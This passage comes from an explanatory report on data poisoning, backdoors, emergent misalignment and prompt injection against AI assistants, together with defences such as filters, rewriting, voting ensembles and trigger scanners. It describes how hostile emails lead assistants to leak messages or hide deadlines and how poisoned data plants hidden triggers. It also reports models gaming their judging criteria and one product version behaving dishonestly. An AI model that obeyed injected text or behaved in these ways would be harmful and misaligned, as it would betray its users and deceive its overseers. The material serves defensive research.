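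The researchers then tried 11 defences that work on the data, but none consistently stopped the transfer. In one, a model with a full description of the attack and its target removed suspicious answers. In another, a different model reworded every answer. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison sorted answers into five classes with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Audits of the finished model did better and sometimes revealed that something was wrong, though they were less successful when a backdoor hid the preference.

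This is strong evidence against relying on filters alone, but the attacker in the study had a large advantage, because every example in the dataset was poisoned in the main experiments. Draganov and colleagues also found that success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, whereas the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied depended on the number of poisoned documents. A developer who mixed such a dataset with a lot of other data would probably weaken the effect.

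### Clean data that strengthens poison

However, a behaviour doesn't always spread through data that shows no sign of it. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that all contained the same user name. They kept only plain lists, so the data contained no German. An ordinary copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt contained the name.

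The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. The new student answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never when it contained a different name or none. A student trained for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so the longer training wasn't responsible.

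Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model that has two weights. One weight links German to the task of continuing a list of numbers, and the other links it to the name:

$$\text{German}=w_{\text{task}}\times\text{task}+w_{\text{name}}\times\text{name}$$

Here "task" is 1 if the prompt asks for numbers and 0 otherwise, "name" is 1 if the prompt contains the name, and "German" is 1 for data from the German-speaking teacher. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the poisoned data requires only that

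$$w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{name}}=1$$

and any split between the two weights fits equally well. Training tends to prefer the split that changes the model least. A whole task is a much bigger feature of a prompt than a single name, so linking German to the task takes a smaller change. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the cost of a split is $w_{\text{task}}^2/100+w_{\text{name}}^2$. The cheapest split is then 100/101 for the task and 1/101 for the name. In an ordinary conversation nobody is asking for numbers, so only the name's weight counts, and the student shows about 1% of the effect.

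The clean lists contain the task without the name, and they come from a model with no German instruction. They therefore require $w_{\text{task}}=0$, which leaves $w_{\text{name}}=1$, so the name accounts for the whole effect. This also fits the team's finding that the German disappeared when they removed the name from every example.

Clarke and colleagues call their model a simplified hypothesis, and it doesn't explain some results. For example, a large enough set of poisoned lists taught another small model to answer in German without any clean data, which the two weights don't predict. The experimental finding matters for developers even if the explanation is wrong, because a company could test a supplier's dataset by training a model on it alone, find nothing, and then unintentionally create a backdoor by adding the dataset to its own clean data.

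The team found the same pattern with the old bird names and in a small program that recognises handwritten digits. In the one test of misalignment among their main experiments, the poisoned data showed a model gaming the criteria used to judge its work, following instructions to do so. After training on this data alone, the student gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under those instructions, not far above the original model's 4.3%. With clean data added, the rate was 15.7%. Under normal instructions, the rate stayed at about the original model's level.

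### Chosen effects and accidents

An attacker could target some of these effects much more precisely than others. Draganov and colleagues chose which subject their models would favour, and Clarke and colleagues chose both the language and the name. Both teams controlled the model that wrote the poisoned data, and they added the data directly to the training set. An outsider would first have to get the data into the training set, and a student model from another family might not respond to it.

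Emergent misalignment gives an attacker far less control. Someone who planted flawed code couldn't choose whether the model would later praise a dictator or recommend a crime, and most of its answers would probably be normal. That might be enough for someone who wanted to damage a model in general, like the activists behind Poison Fountain, but it would be of little use to an attacker who wanted a particular company's chatbot to recommend a particular bank.

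Training can also cause unwanted behaviour by accident, as it did in one widely used product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. The company removed this training for Opus 4.8, which no longer showed the behaviour in a simulated retail business. The new model also made less money there, because scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals. Nobody intended the dishonesty, so this wasn't data poisoning, but the developer still had to find a cause that wasn't obvious from the data, and the model lost some useful abilities when that cause was removed.

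Subliminal learning could also spread unwanted traits by accident. Developers often train new models on text from earlier ones, and models from the same company are more likely to share a starting point than models from different companies. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if a developer trains one model on the output of several specialised ones, an unwanted trait from one specialist could reappear in the new model, but only when a user asks about that specialist's subject. They have not shown this happening in a commercial system.

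### Small models, artificial data and low rates

Much of this research uses models far smaller than commercial ones. Clarke and colleagues used language models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and many of Tang and colleagues' models had only 160 million. Model size is less of a concern for the research on emergent misalignment, which researchers found in the commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although newer models have since surpassed these two.

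The artificial data is a bigger problem. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the persona patterns and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same content did. Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Planting villainous stories on the web therefore looks like a poor way to corrupt a model. Post-training is more exposed because developers use questions and answers at that stage, many of them written by models.

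Low misalignment rates are hard to interpret without knowing the model's rate before fine-tuning. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports rates of 5.88% and 4.52% for models trained on odd but harmless preferences, close to the 4.01% that other researchers found after training on deliberately bad code. These results may mean that almost any strange data can cause a little misalignment. They may also show hardly any effect, since Clarke and colleagues' model scored 4.3% on their test before fine-tuning.

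Other models assign the scores, which adds uncertainty. Li and colleagues compared their judge's scores with a person's on 200 answers and found a correlation of only 0.60. Two judges agreed more closely in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, and they ranked the eight tested models in the same order.

Superficial features of the data can also change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by training on risky financial advice, then appeared to reverse it with only 40 good examples. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they made the lengths similar. Some published remedies may be flawed in the same way.

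Results also don't carry over reliably from one model to another. The bird names had a much weaker effect on open models than on GPT-4.1, and phantom transfer succeeded almost completely in one model and barely at all in another. Some of Ye and colleagues' datasets didn't have the same effect again even when the team repeated the training on the same model. An attacker would often be unsure of the outcome, and a developer who saw no side effect in one training run couldn't assume the next would have none.

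## Malicious data the system reads while in use

An attacker can put malicious text where a finished AI system will read it, without changing the model's weights. Suppose Maria, who runs a small building firm, has an AI assistant that reads her inbox, searches the firm's files and sends email. Anyone who knows her address can email her instructions meant for the assistant, and it may follow them the next time she asks about new email.

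How long the effect lasts depends on where the text ends up. Text that the assistant reads in one conversation affects only that conversation. If the text gets into the assistant's stored memory or the files it searches, the effect lasts until somebody removes the text. If the model learns from the text, the effect lasts until the developer retrains or withdraws the model.

### Why an assistant may obey a stranger's email

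When Maria asks for a summary of her inbox, software joins the developer's standing instructions, her request and the text of the emails into one sequence of tokens. The model then gives each possible response $y$ a probability

$$p_\theta(y\mid s,u,d)$$

where $s$ is the developer's instructions, $u$ is Maria's request, $d$ is the text of the emails and $\theta$ is the weights. Data poisoning changes $\theta$. Prompt injection changes only $d$, where the attacker hides the instructions, but $d$ enters the same calculation as $s$ and $u$.

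Developers mark where each part of the sequence begins, and they train models to prioritize instructions from the developer and the user over any others. This helps, but the marks are only more tokens, and the priority is a tendency learned from examples. Database software can separate instructions from data more strictly, because a programmer can send the command and a customer's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix, because language models do not distinguish between data and instructions.

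The assistant also cannot ignore every request that arrives by email. If Maria asks it to deal with her inbox and a customer has requested a copy of an invoice, she would want the assistant to send it. The assistant has to judge which requests she would approve, and an attacker can make a harmful request look like ordinary business.

Anthropic describes an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks an AI assistant to summarize the inbox, the assistant also forwards the messages if the attack succeeds. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. A specially written email could make it leak sensitive information without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had already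 fixed the flaw and knew of no customer who had lost data through it.

Maria might not notice such an attack, because she normally sees only the assistant's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message makes the assistant mark a reminder about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Many agents keep a record of their actions, but the researchers point out that these records are too long and complicated for most people to check.

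### How often prompt injection succeeds

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) reported that prompt injection succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts. In newer results, the success rate ranges from almost zero to more than half, depending on the model, the task and how much the attacker can practise.

Dziemian and colleagues report a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models of late 2025. The agents used tools such as email, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for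 Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer.

These rates don't measure how likely Maria's assistant is to fail. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-exchange attack. But an average over attempts can make an agent look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. The number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the competition, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

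Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a fixed test. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 of these attacks. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. An estimate of about half is therefore still realistic for some leading models, but far too high for others.

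Scores on a fixed test can go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a score of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of this test. The same model scored 4.8% in the September results. Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios by then, which probably explains much of the rise, although it had also changed how it ran the model.

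An attacker who can adjust the text after each failure does much better. Gray Swan also builds an automated attacker and trains it on the test tasks. The table shows how Fable 5.1 did against two versions of this attacker in coding tasks and one version in tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen. The browser test used attacks that testers had developed against an older Claude model. The extra safeguards are programs that look for injected instructions in what the agent reads. In the browser test, they also include a program that blocks dangerous actions.

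| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without extra safeguards | Tasks with at least one success | Successful attempts with extra safeguards | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
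| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding and computer tests allowed 200 attempts at each task, and the browser test allowed ten. Few criminals could practise that many times on the exact system they meant to attack, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Even so, the stronger attacker beat the safeguards at least once in 36 of the 40 coding tasks. The safeguards reduce the number of successful attacks, but they do not make an agent safe from a determined attacker.

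Anthropic's product passes requests that look like risky security work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and in the coding tests the stronger attacker succeeded only through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The comparison may make Fable 5.1 look safer than it is if the most dangerous attacks were also the most likely to go to the older model. Still, passing requests to the older model, a safeguard against one kind of misuse, seems to have made the product as a whole easier to hijack.

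Agents that operate a computer through its screen appear to have become much more resistant to attacks in 2026. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, a single attack on such an agent worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In September, 200 attempts per task succeeded in two of 14 tasks, or about 14%. The tests may also have differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

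The figures for Opus 4.6 also show that attempts are not independent of one another. If each attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

$$1-(1-0.178)^{200}\approx 1$$

which is well above the 78.6% that Anthropic measured. Some tasks must have resisted nearly every attempt, while others gave way easily.

The same caution applies to an attack on many people at once. Suppose an email hijacks an assistant 0.1% of the time and the attacker sends it to 1,000 people. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. But many of those people will use the same model, so an email that works on one assistant is more likely to work on others. A low average success rate could then come from a few emails that succeed widely and many that fail everywhere.

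Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found fraudulent emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual text meant to fool people. This shows that criminals have begun using the method, but not what share of assistants follow the instructions. Evidence from products in use may improve, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest with cash prizes for attacks on production agents. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

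### Poisoned memory and document collections

Some assistants save notes about a user and put them into the context window of later conversations. Maria might tell hers once that she prefers short replies and never have to repeat it. With $m$ standing for these notes, the model's probabilities become

$$p_\theta(y\mid s,m,u,d)$$

and a false note in $m$ can affect every conversation in which the software includes it. If a malicious email led Maria's assistant to record the wrong bank account for a supplier, she could delete the email, start a new conversation a month later and still pay the wrong person. Nothing she typed that day would explain the mistake.

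The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated in February 2025 that hidden instructions in a document could change what Google's Gemini stored in its long-term memory. Google rated the risk as low because the attack required the user to do something and because Gemini shows users a notice when it updates its memory. An attentive user can then remove the false entry immediately, but users who see notices of harmless updates every day may stop reading them.

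A shared document collection exposes more people. Many companies connect an assistant to a searchable store of files, and software copies the passages that seem most relevant to a question into the context window. If somebody puts a false price list in the firm's shared folder, Maria's assistant and those of her colleagues may quote from it. The file needn't contain instructions, because a wrong price alone can mislead the assistant. The journalist's hot-dog hoax probably worked this way, with the public web as the document collection.

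The false price list affects an answer only when the search selects it. This limits the damage but also makes the problem harder to find, much as a rare trigger hides a backdoor. But the firm can read its own files and make the assistant name the documents behind each answer. Once someone finds the bad file, they can stop the assistant from using it again by deleting it and any copies in the search index, without retraining the model. Someone must still check for mistakes the file has already caused, such as a wrong price in a signed contract or in a summary the assistant saved elsewhere.

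### Learning from users: Microsoft's Tay

Some systems learn from their users, so malicious conversations can change how a system treats everyone. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft made Tay talk like a 19-year-old American woman and described it as a research project on conversation. The company had some reason for confidence, because Xiaoice, its similar chatbot in China, had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident.

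Within hours, Twitter users were sending Tay racist, sexist and conspiratorial messages. Tay would repeat whatever a user asked it to, and many users exploited this to publish their words under its name. Tay also posted offensive replies that were not simple repetition, such as saying the Holocaust was made up when somebody asked whether it had happened.

Microsoft deleted some of the posts and took Tay offline about 16 hours after its release. By then it had posted more than 96,000 times, about 100 times a minute, which was too fast for a few employees to check each post before it appeared. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian,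 2016) quotes Lee's description of the posts as "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets".

Lee wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March the company accidentally put it back online during testing. Tay posted about drugs, then got stuck sending the same message several times a second, and the repeated messages reached the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it offline again and released a different chatbot, Zo, that December.

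How Tay learned is much less clear than what it posted. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, written a year later, reports that Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model. Neither statement shows whether the conversations changed Tay's weights. Tay could instead have stored users' phrases and reused them, or picked up the offensive content from the conversation in progress. It also gave prepared answers on some sensitive topics, and journalists suspected that staff had begun editing its posts during the day. Outsiders also don't know whether Microsoft built in Tay's ability to repeat messages or Tay learned it.

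Tay fits best among systems that learn from users, because Microsoft advertised it as one and Vassilev and colleagues list it as a system that kept learning after its release. The messages Tay repeated are weak evidence that it learned, since a program that learns nothing can repeat a sentence. They resemble an attack on a single conversation, except that Tay published the result publicly. If Tay only stored phrases, its problem was closer to a poisoned memory shared by all its users, and Microsoft could in principle have deleted the bad entries. The popular account that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist in a day is therefore plausible for some of its posts and probably wrong for many others.

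Developers of most current assistants use people's conversations only to train later versions, which gives them time to filter the data and test the result. The delay wouldn't necessarily stop a subtle attack. Hillel and colleagues used one user's prompts and votes to change a model for everybody. The false facts they taught it would be much harder to spot than Tay's insults.

### How this compares with poisoned training data

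The table compares the main places where malicious text could affect Maria's assistant.

| Where the text is | How long the effect can last | What stops it | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email in one conversation | Until the conversation ends | Starting a new conversation without the email | Maria and the people her assistant deals with |
| The assistant's memory | Across later conversations | Deleting the false note | Maria and the people her assistant deals with |
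| A shared document collection | As long as searches find the document | Removing the document and its copies | Everyone whose assistant searches the collection |
| Data the model has learned from | Across all conversations with that model | Retraining or withdrawing the model | Everyone who uses the model, or another model built from it |

An email that stays in the inbox can have a longer effect than the table shows, because the assistant will read it again whenever Maria asks for another summary. Maria can stop an attack in a second by closing the conversation, but that doesn't undo what the assistant has already done, such as letting a stranger read a confidential message.

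Prompt injection is usually easier to investigate than poisoned training data. The malicious text was in the context window when the assistant misbehaved, so a developer with a full record can find it, remove it and run the same request again. If the misbehaviour disappears, the text was probably the cause, although the developer should repeat the test because a model's answers vary. When a backdoor in the weights causes the misbehaviour, the record may contain only an ordinary request that happened to include the trigger, and the documents that created the backdoor are among billions of others in the training data.

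Developers can also test for prompt injection before release by writing their own hostile emails. They don't need to guess a trigger that someone planted years earlier, so they can publish success rates like those for Fable 5.1. No comparable figure exists for unknown backdoors in commercial models, because testers can't measure how often a backdoor works without knowing its trigger. There are many alarming figures on prompt injection partly because researchers can measure it.

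Prompt injection is probably a more immediate danger to most people than poisoned training data. An attacker needs only an email address, gets a result quickly and can try again with different wording. Poisoning a model's training data takes longer and may fail at several stages, but one success can affect people who have never received a message from the attacker. Maria can reduce her exposure to prompt injection by not letting the assistant read messages from strangers, but she can't do much about what its model learned before she bought it.

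Reversing a single injection is also much easier than removing the weakness that allowed it. A model's tendency to follow instructions contained in data it is only meant to process comes from its weights, so the weakness is present in every new conversation. Developers can reduce it with further training or put safeguards around the model, but neither has removed it.

### How the same text can later enter training

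A web page that misleads an assistant today can become training data for the next model. Anthropic collects public pages with its own web crawler, which skips pages that require a password or sign-in. It can't reach Maria's inbox, but it could collect the same malicious email from a mailing list's public archive. Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and came out that September, so a page can affect a released model within a few months.

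Conversations can also end up in training data. If Maria uses a feedback button to report a bad summary, the developer may receive the conversation and the email that caused the problem. She would be trying to help, and wouldn't know she was passing on an attacker's text.

The text won't necessarily have the same effect in training as it had in her inbox. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a hidden instruction like any other text and doesn't carry it out. One such page among billions would probably make little difference, although Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents written to plant a backdoor can succeed. In post-training, the effect depends on how the developer uses the conversation. Treating the assistant's obedience to the email as a good example would make similar obedience more likely, while labeling it as a failure can help train a model to resist such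 emails. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models to support this kind of work.

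## Keeping poison out, finding it and removing it

A developer can try to keep malicious data out of training, look for its effects in the finished model, or repair the model once somebody has found a problem. Researchers have published methods for each, and some work well in the laboratory. But the tests nearly always use poison that researchers planted, so the testers know what there is to find. A developer checking a real model doesn't know whether it contains any poison.

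### Records of where data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who could have altered it. An integrity check, like those on image datasets, can show whether a single file has been altered since publication.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend keeping auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. They also recommend strict access controls, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and programmes to catch malicious employees.

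A good record identifies a document's source but doesn't show that the document can be trusted. For most web pages, the developer has an address and a date. A stranger's comment on a newspaper's website arrives under the newspaper's address, so a developer who trusts the newspaper will trust the comment too.

Provenance records are probably most useful after an attack. If a developer discovers one malicious document, good records show what else came from the same source and which models trained on it. Without them, the developer has to search the entire dataset again.

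### Why filters must be nearly perfect

Filters can catch some poison. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the training data was poisoned, seven conversations got the top rating, and five of those were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, three got the top rating, and one of those was poisoned.

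Lamerton and Roger point out that one correct flag is enough to start an investigation. But in the first case, a sample of 100 would contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the top rating probably missed more than half of them. Sampling also works only when poison is fairly common. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among the 3.87 billion in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, a developer would need to sample about 46 million documents to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one.

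The developer therefore has to screen everything, and then even rare mistakes add up. Let $P$ be the number of poisoned documents, $C$ the number of clean ones, $r$ the share of the poison that the filter catches and $f$ the share of clean documents that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged documents that really are poisoned is

$$\frac{rP}{rP+fC}$$

Suppose a filter catches 99% of the 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags only one clean document in 1,000. It would flag about 3.87 million clean documents and 248 poisoned ones, or about one poisoned document in every 15,600 flagged. Checking them all at a minute each would take one person about 32 years of full-time work. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only one in about 15 million clean documents.

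A developer could skip the checking and discard everything the filter flags. Losing 0.1% of the clean data would hardly matter, since developers already throw away most of what they collect. But the filter would still miss some poison. Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would have been good enough. If there were 25,000 poisoned documents, still fewer than one in 150,000, the filter would have to catch 99.6% of them to leave only 100.

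The developer can't easily tell whether a filter is that good, because it can measure the catch rate only on poison it already has. A filter that catches every known example may miss a new kind. Some poison has no suspicious content to catch. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, poison carrying hidden preferences got past the filtering model even when the model had a full description of the attack.

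### Rewriting the training data

A developer can have a language model rewrite all of the documents instead of deciding which to drop, in the hope that the useful content survives and the poison doesn't. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this on example answers for post-training. For each training example, their software finds similar examples in a trusted collection and gives them to the rewriting model to show it what harmless text on the subject looks like. The developer then trains on the rewritten version.

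Halloran and Bhatt tried five known backdoor attacks on four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The attack success rates in the table are averages over all of these attacks and models. The times are for one attack on the largest model and cover rewriting, training and running the finished model on the test.

| Defence | Average attack success rate | Total time in one test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
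| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without trusted examples | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| Screening the finished model's words as it writes | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |
| Changing the training procedure | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |

Rewriting with trusted examples cut the attacks' average success rate by more than half and added 38.5% to the running time. A developer spends this extra time only once, whereas screening the model's output slows down every answer. Rewriting also did not, on average, lower the models' scores on seven standard tests of ability.

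The method also helped against poison without a trigger. After training on a dataset in which 2% of the examples were malicious, the 8-billion-weight model complied with 72.0% of harmful requests, up from 2.1% before training. Rewriting reduced this to 33.4%, a large improvement but still too high for the model to be released.

Halloran and Bhatt also prove that, in their mathematical model, giving the rewriter trusted examples always raises the probability of a harmless result. The theorem doesn't give the size of the increase, so the case for the method depends on the experiments, where success rates after rewriting ranged from 16.5% for one model to 44.6% for another.

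All five backdoors made a model comply with requests it should refuse, so the poisoned text contained visible harmful content, which the rewriter had instructions to remove. Draganov and colleagues also had a model reword every answer in their dataset, but this didn't remove the hidden preference, probably because the answers contained nothing visibly harmful. Rewriting is therefore a promising defence against visibly harmful poison, but a doubtful one when the poison looks ordinary.

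The experiments were also small. Rewriting the whole dataset took about a minute, but a pretraining collection contains trillions of tokens. Graf and colleagues found that gibberish rarely survived the rewriting of web pages, but nobody has published a test of whether rewriting stops a backdoor at pretraining scale. The developer must also trust the model that does the rewriting.

### Letting many models vote

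Unlike filters and rewriting, a defence from a 2021 paper by Levine and Feizi comes with a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned data contains. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* lists the paper among the defences that act during training.

The developer splits the training data into 100 separate parts, using a fixed rule that assigns each item based on its own content, and trains one model on each part. All 100 models vote on each question, and the most common answer wins. A poisoned item goes into only one part, so at worst it changes one model's vote.

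Suppose 70 models say that a photograph shows a swan and 30 say it shows a goose. Each changed vote takes one from the swan and gives one to the goose, which shrinks the lead of 40 by two. After 19 changes the swan still wins by 51 to 49, and the twentieth produces a tie. In general, if the leading answer has $n_A$ votes and its closest rival has $n_B$, the result is safe against $k$ poisoned items as long as

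$$k<\frac{n_A-n_B}{2}$$

This works for a classifier that recognises birds, because the models need little compute and their answers are easy to count. Large language models need much more compute, and their answers are harder to count. If someone asks for a letter to their landlord, 100 models will write 100 different letters, and there may be no majority for any of them. Answering would also take about 100 times as much compute as using one model.

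Each model would be much weaker, too. One hundredth of Olmo 3's pretraining data is about 59 billion tokens, which suits a model with only 3 billion weights by the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight. The guarantee would still be too small for the attacks that worry developers, because even a unanimous vote of 100 models is safe against only 49 poisoned documents. A guarantee against 250 would take a unanimous vote of at least 501 models, each trained on about 12 billion tokens.

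The guarantee is for the worst case, so actual protection could be better. If 250 poisoned documents were spread over 100 parts, each model would train on two or three of them, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few for their backdoor. If a backdoor needs a roughly constant number of documents, splitting the data should be a strong defence. Nobody seems to have tested this on language models, and running so many models is expensive, so developers have little reason to try.

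Voting would take less compute if developers started all 100 models from one pretrained model and split only the post-training data among them. The guarantee would then cover only the post-training data, because all 100 models would share any poison from pretraining.

### Looking inside the model

If poison gets into training, the developer may still be able to find its effects. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A backdoor has to change some of these numbers when the trigger appears, or the output would stay the same.

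*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examined these changes in models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. The researchers broke the activations down into simpler patterns and found some that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Not all of these patterns controlled the behaviour, so finding a pattern that responds to the trigger doesn't necessarily give the developer a way to switch the backdoor off. The researchers also already knew the trigger, which a developer wouldn't.

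Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, don't need to know the trigger. They take a second model that they believe is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are. For a prompt $x$, the score is

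$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{\text{clean}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert$$

where $h_l$ stands for the activations at layer $l$. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the clean model didn't learn to copy. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also tend to score high, so the developer can get a hint without hitting on the trigger itself.

The team tested eight backdoors, four of their own and four from other researchers, and ranked 518 groups of prompts by score. On a scale where 1 means the groups related to the backdoor come first, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random orders averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The method did clearly better than random for every backdoor, but with the lower-scoring rankings a person would have to read through many irrelevant prompts.

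Two features of the test make the results look better than a developer should expect. First, Haselhorst and colleagues put a few groups related to the triggers into the pool by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. Second, a ranking always puts something at the top, even for a clean model, so a developer can't tell from the ranking alone whether there is a backdoor. The method also needs a second model that really is clean.

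### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model has a backdoor, and its results are among the best published. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) built it on the observation that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gets the model to produce about 500 pieces of text without giving it a real question, and many of these resemble its training data. It then picks out fragments that recur.

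Next, the scanner adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model may process the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its choice of words may become much less varied, or its output may differ sharply from its output without the fragment. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten most suspicious fragments changes the model's behaviour.

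Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the method on 47 models with backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 (88%) of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Thirteen is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, the chance of seeing no false alarm among 13 would be

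$$0.8^{13}\approx 0.055$$

or about one in 18. A company scanning a public library of thousands of models would need a much tighter estimate than this before acting on every alarm.

Many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their trigger, so the scanner can identify a backdoored model without recovering the exact trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original.

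The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who only has access through an online service can't use it. The researchers assumed that the attacker added the backdoor by training on example answers, and they mostly studied triggers made of fixed text. The scanner's final step needs a way to score a change in behaviour. For insecure code, the researchers used software that checks programs for known weaknesses, but other kinds of harm would need a different check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

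The scanner's success may also depend on how strongly the model has memorised the poison. When Haselhorst and colleagues ran the scanner on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. They could strengthen that evidence by combining the scanner with their own method, which suggests that developers should use both.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to search for, because there may be no particular phrase to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the search easier by assuming they already knew the harmful action and only had to find its trigger. Their methods recovered the trigger in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

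### Independent audits

A developer can also ask outsiders to investigate a model without telling them what might be wrong with it. In an early exercise, three of four research teams worked out the hidden objective that another team had trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) builds on that exercise.

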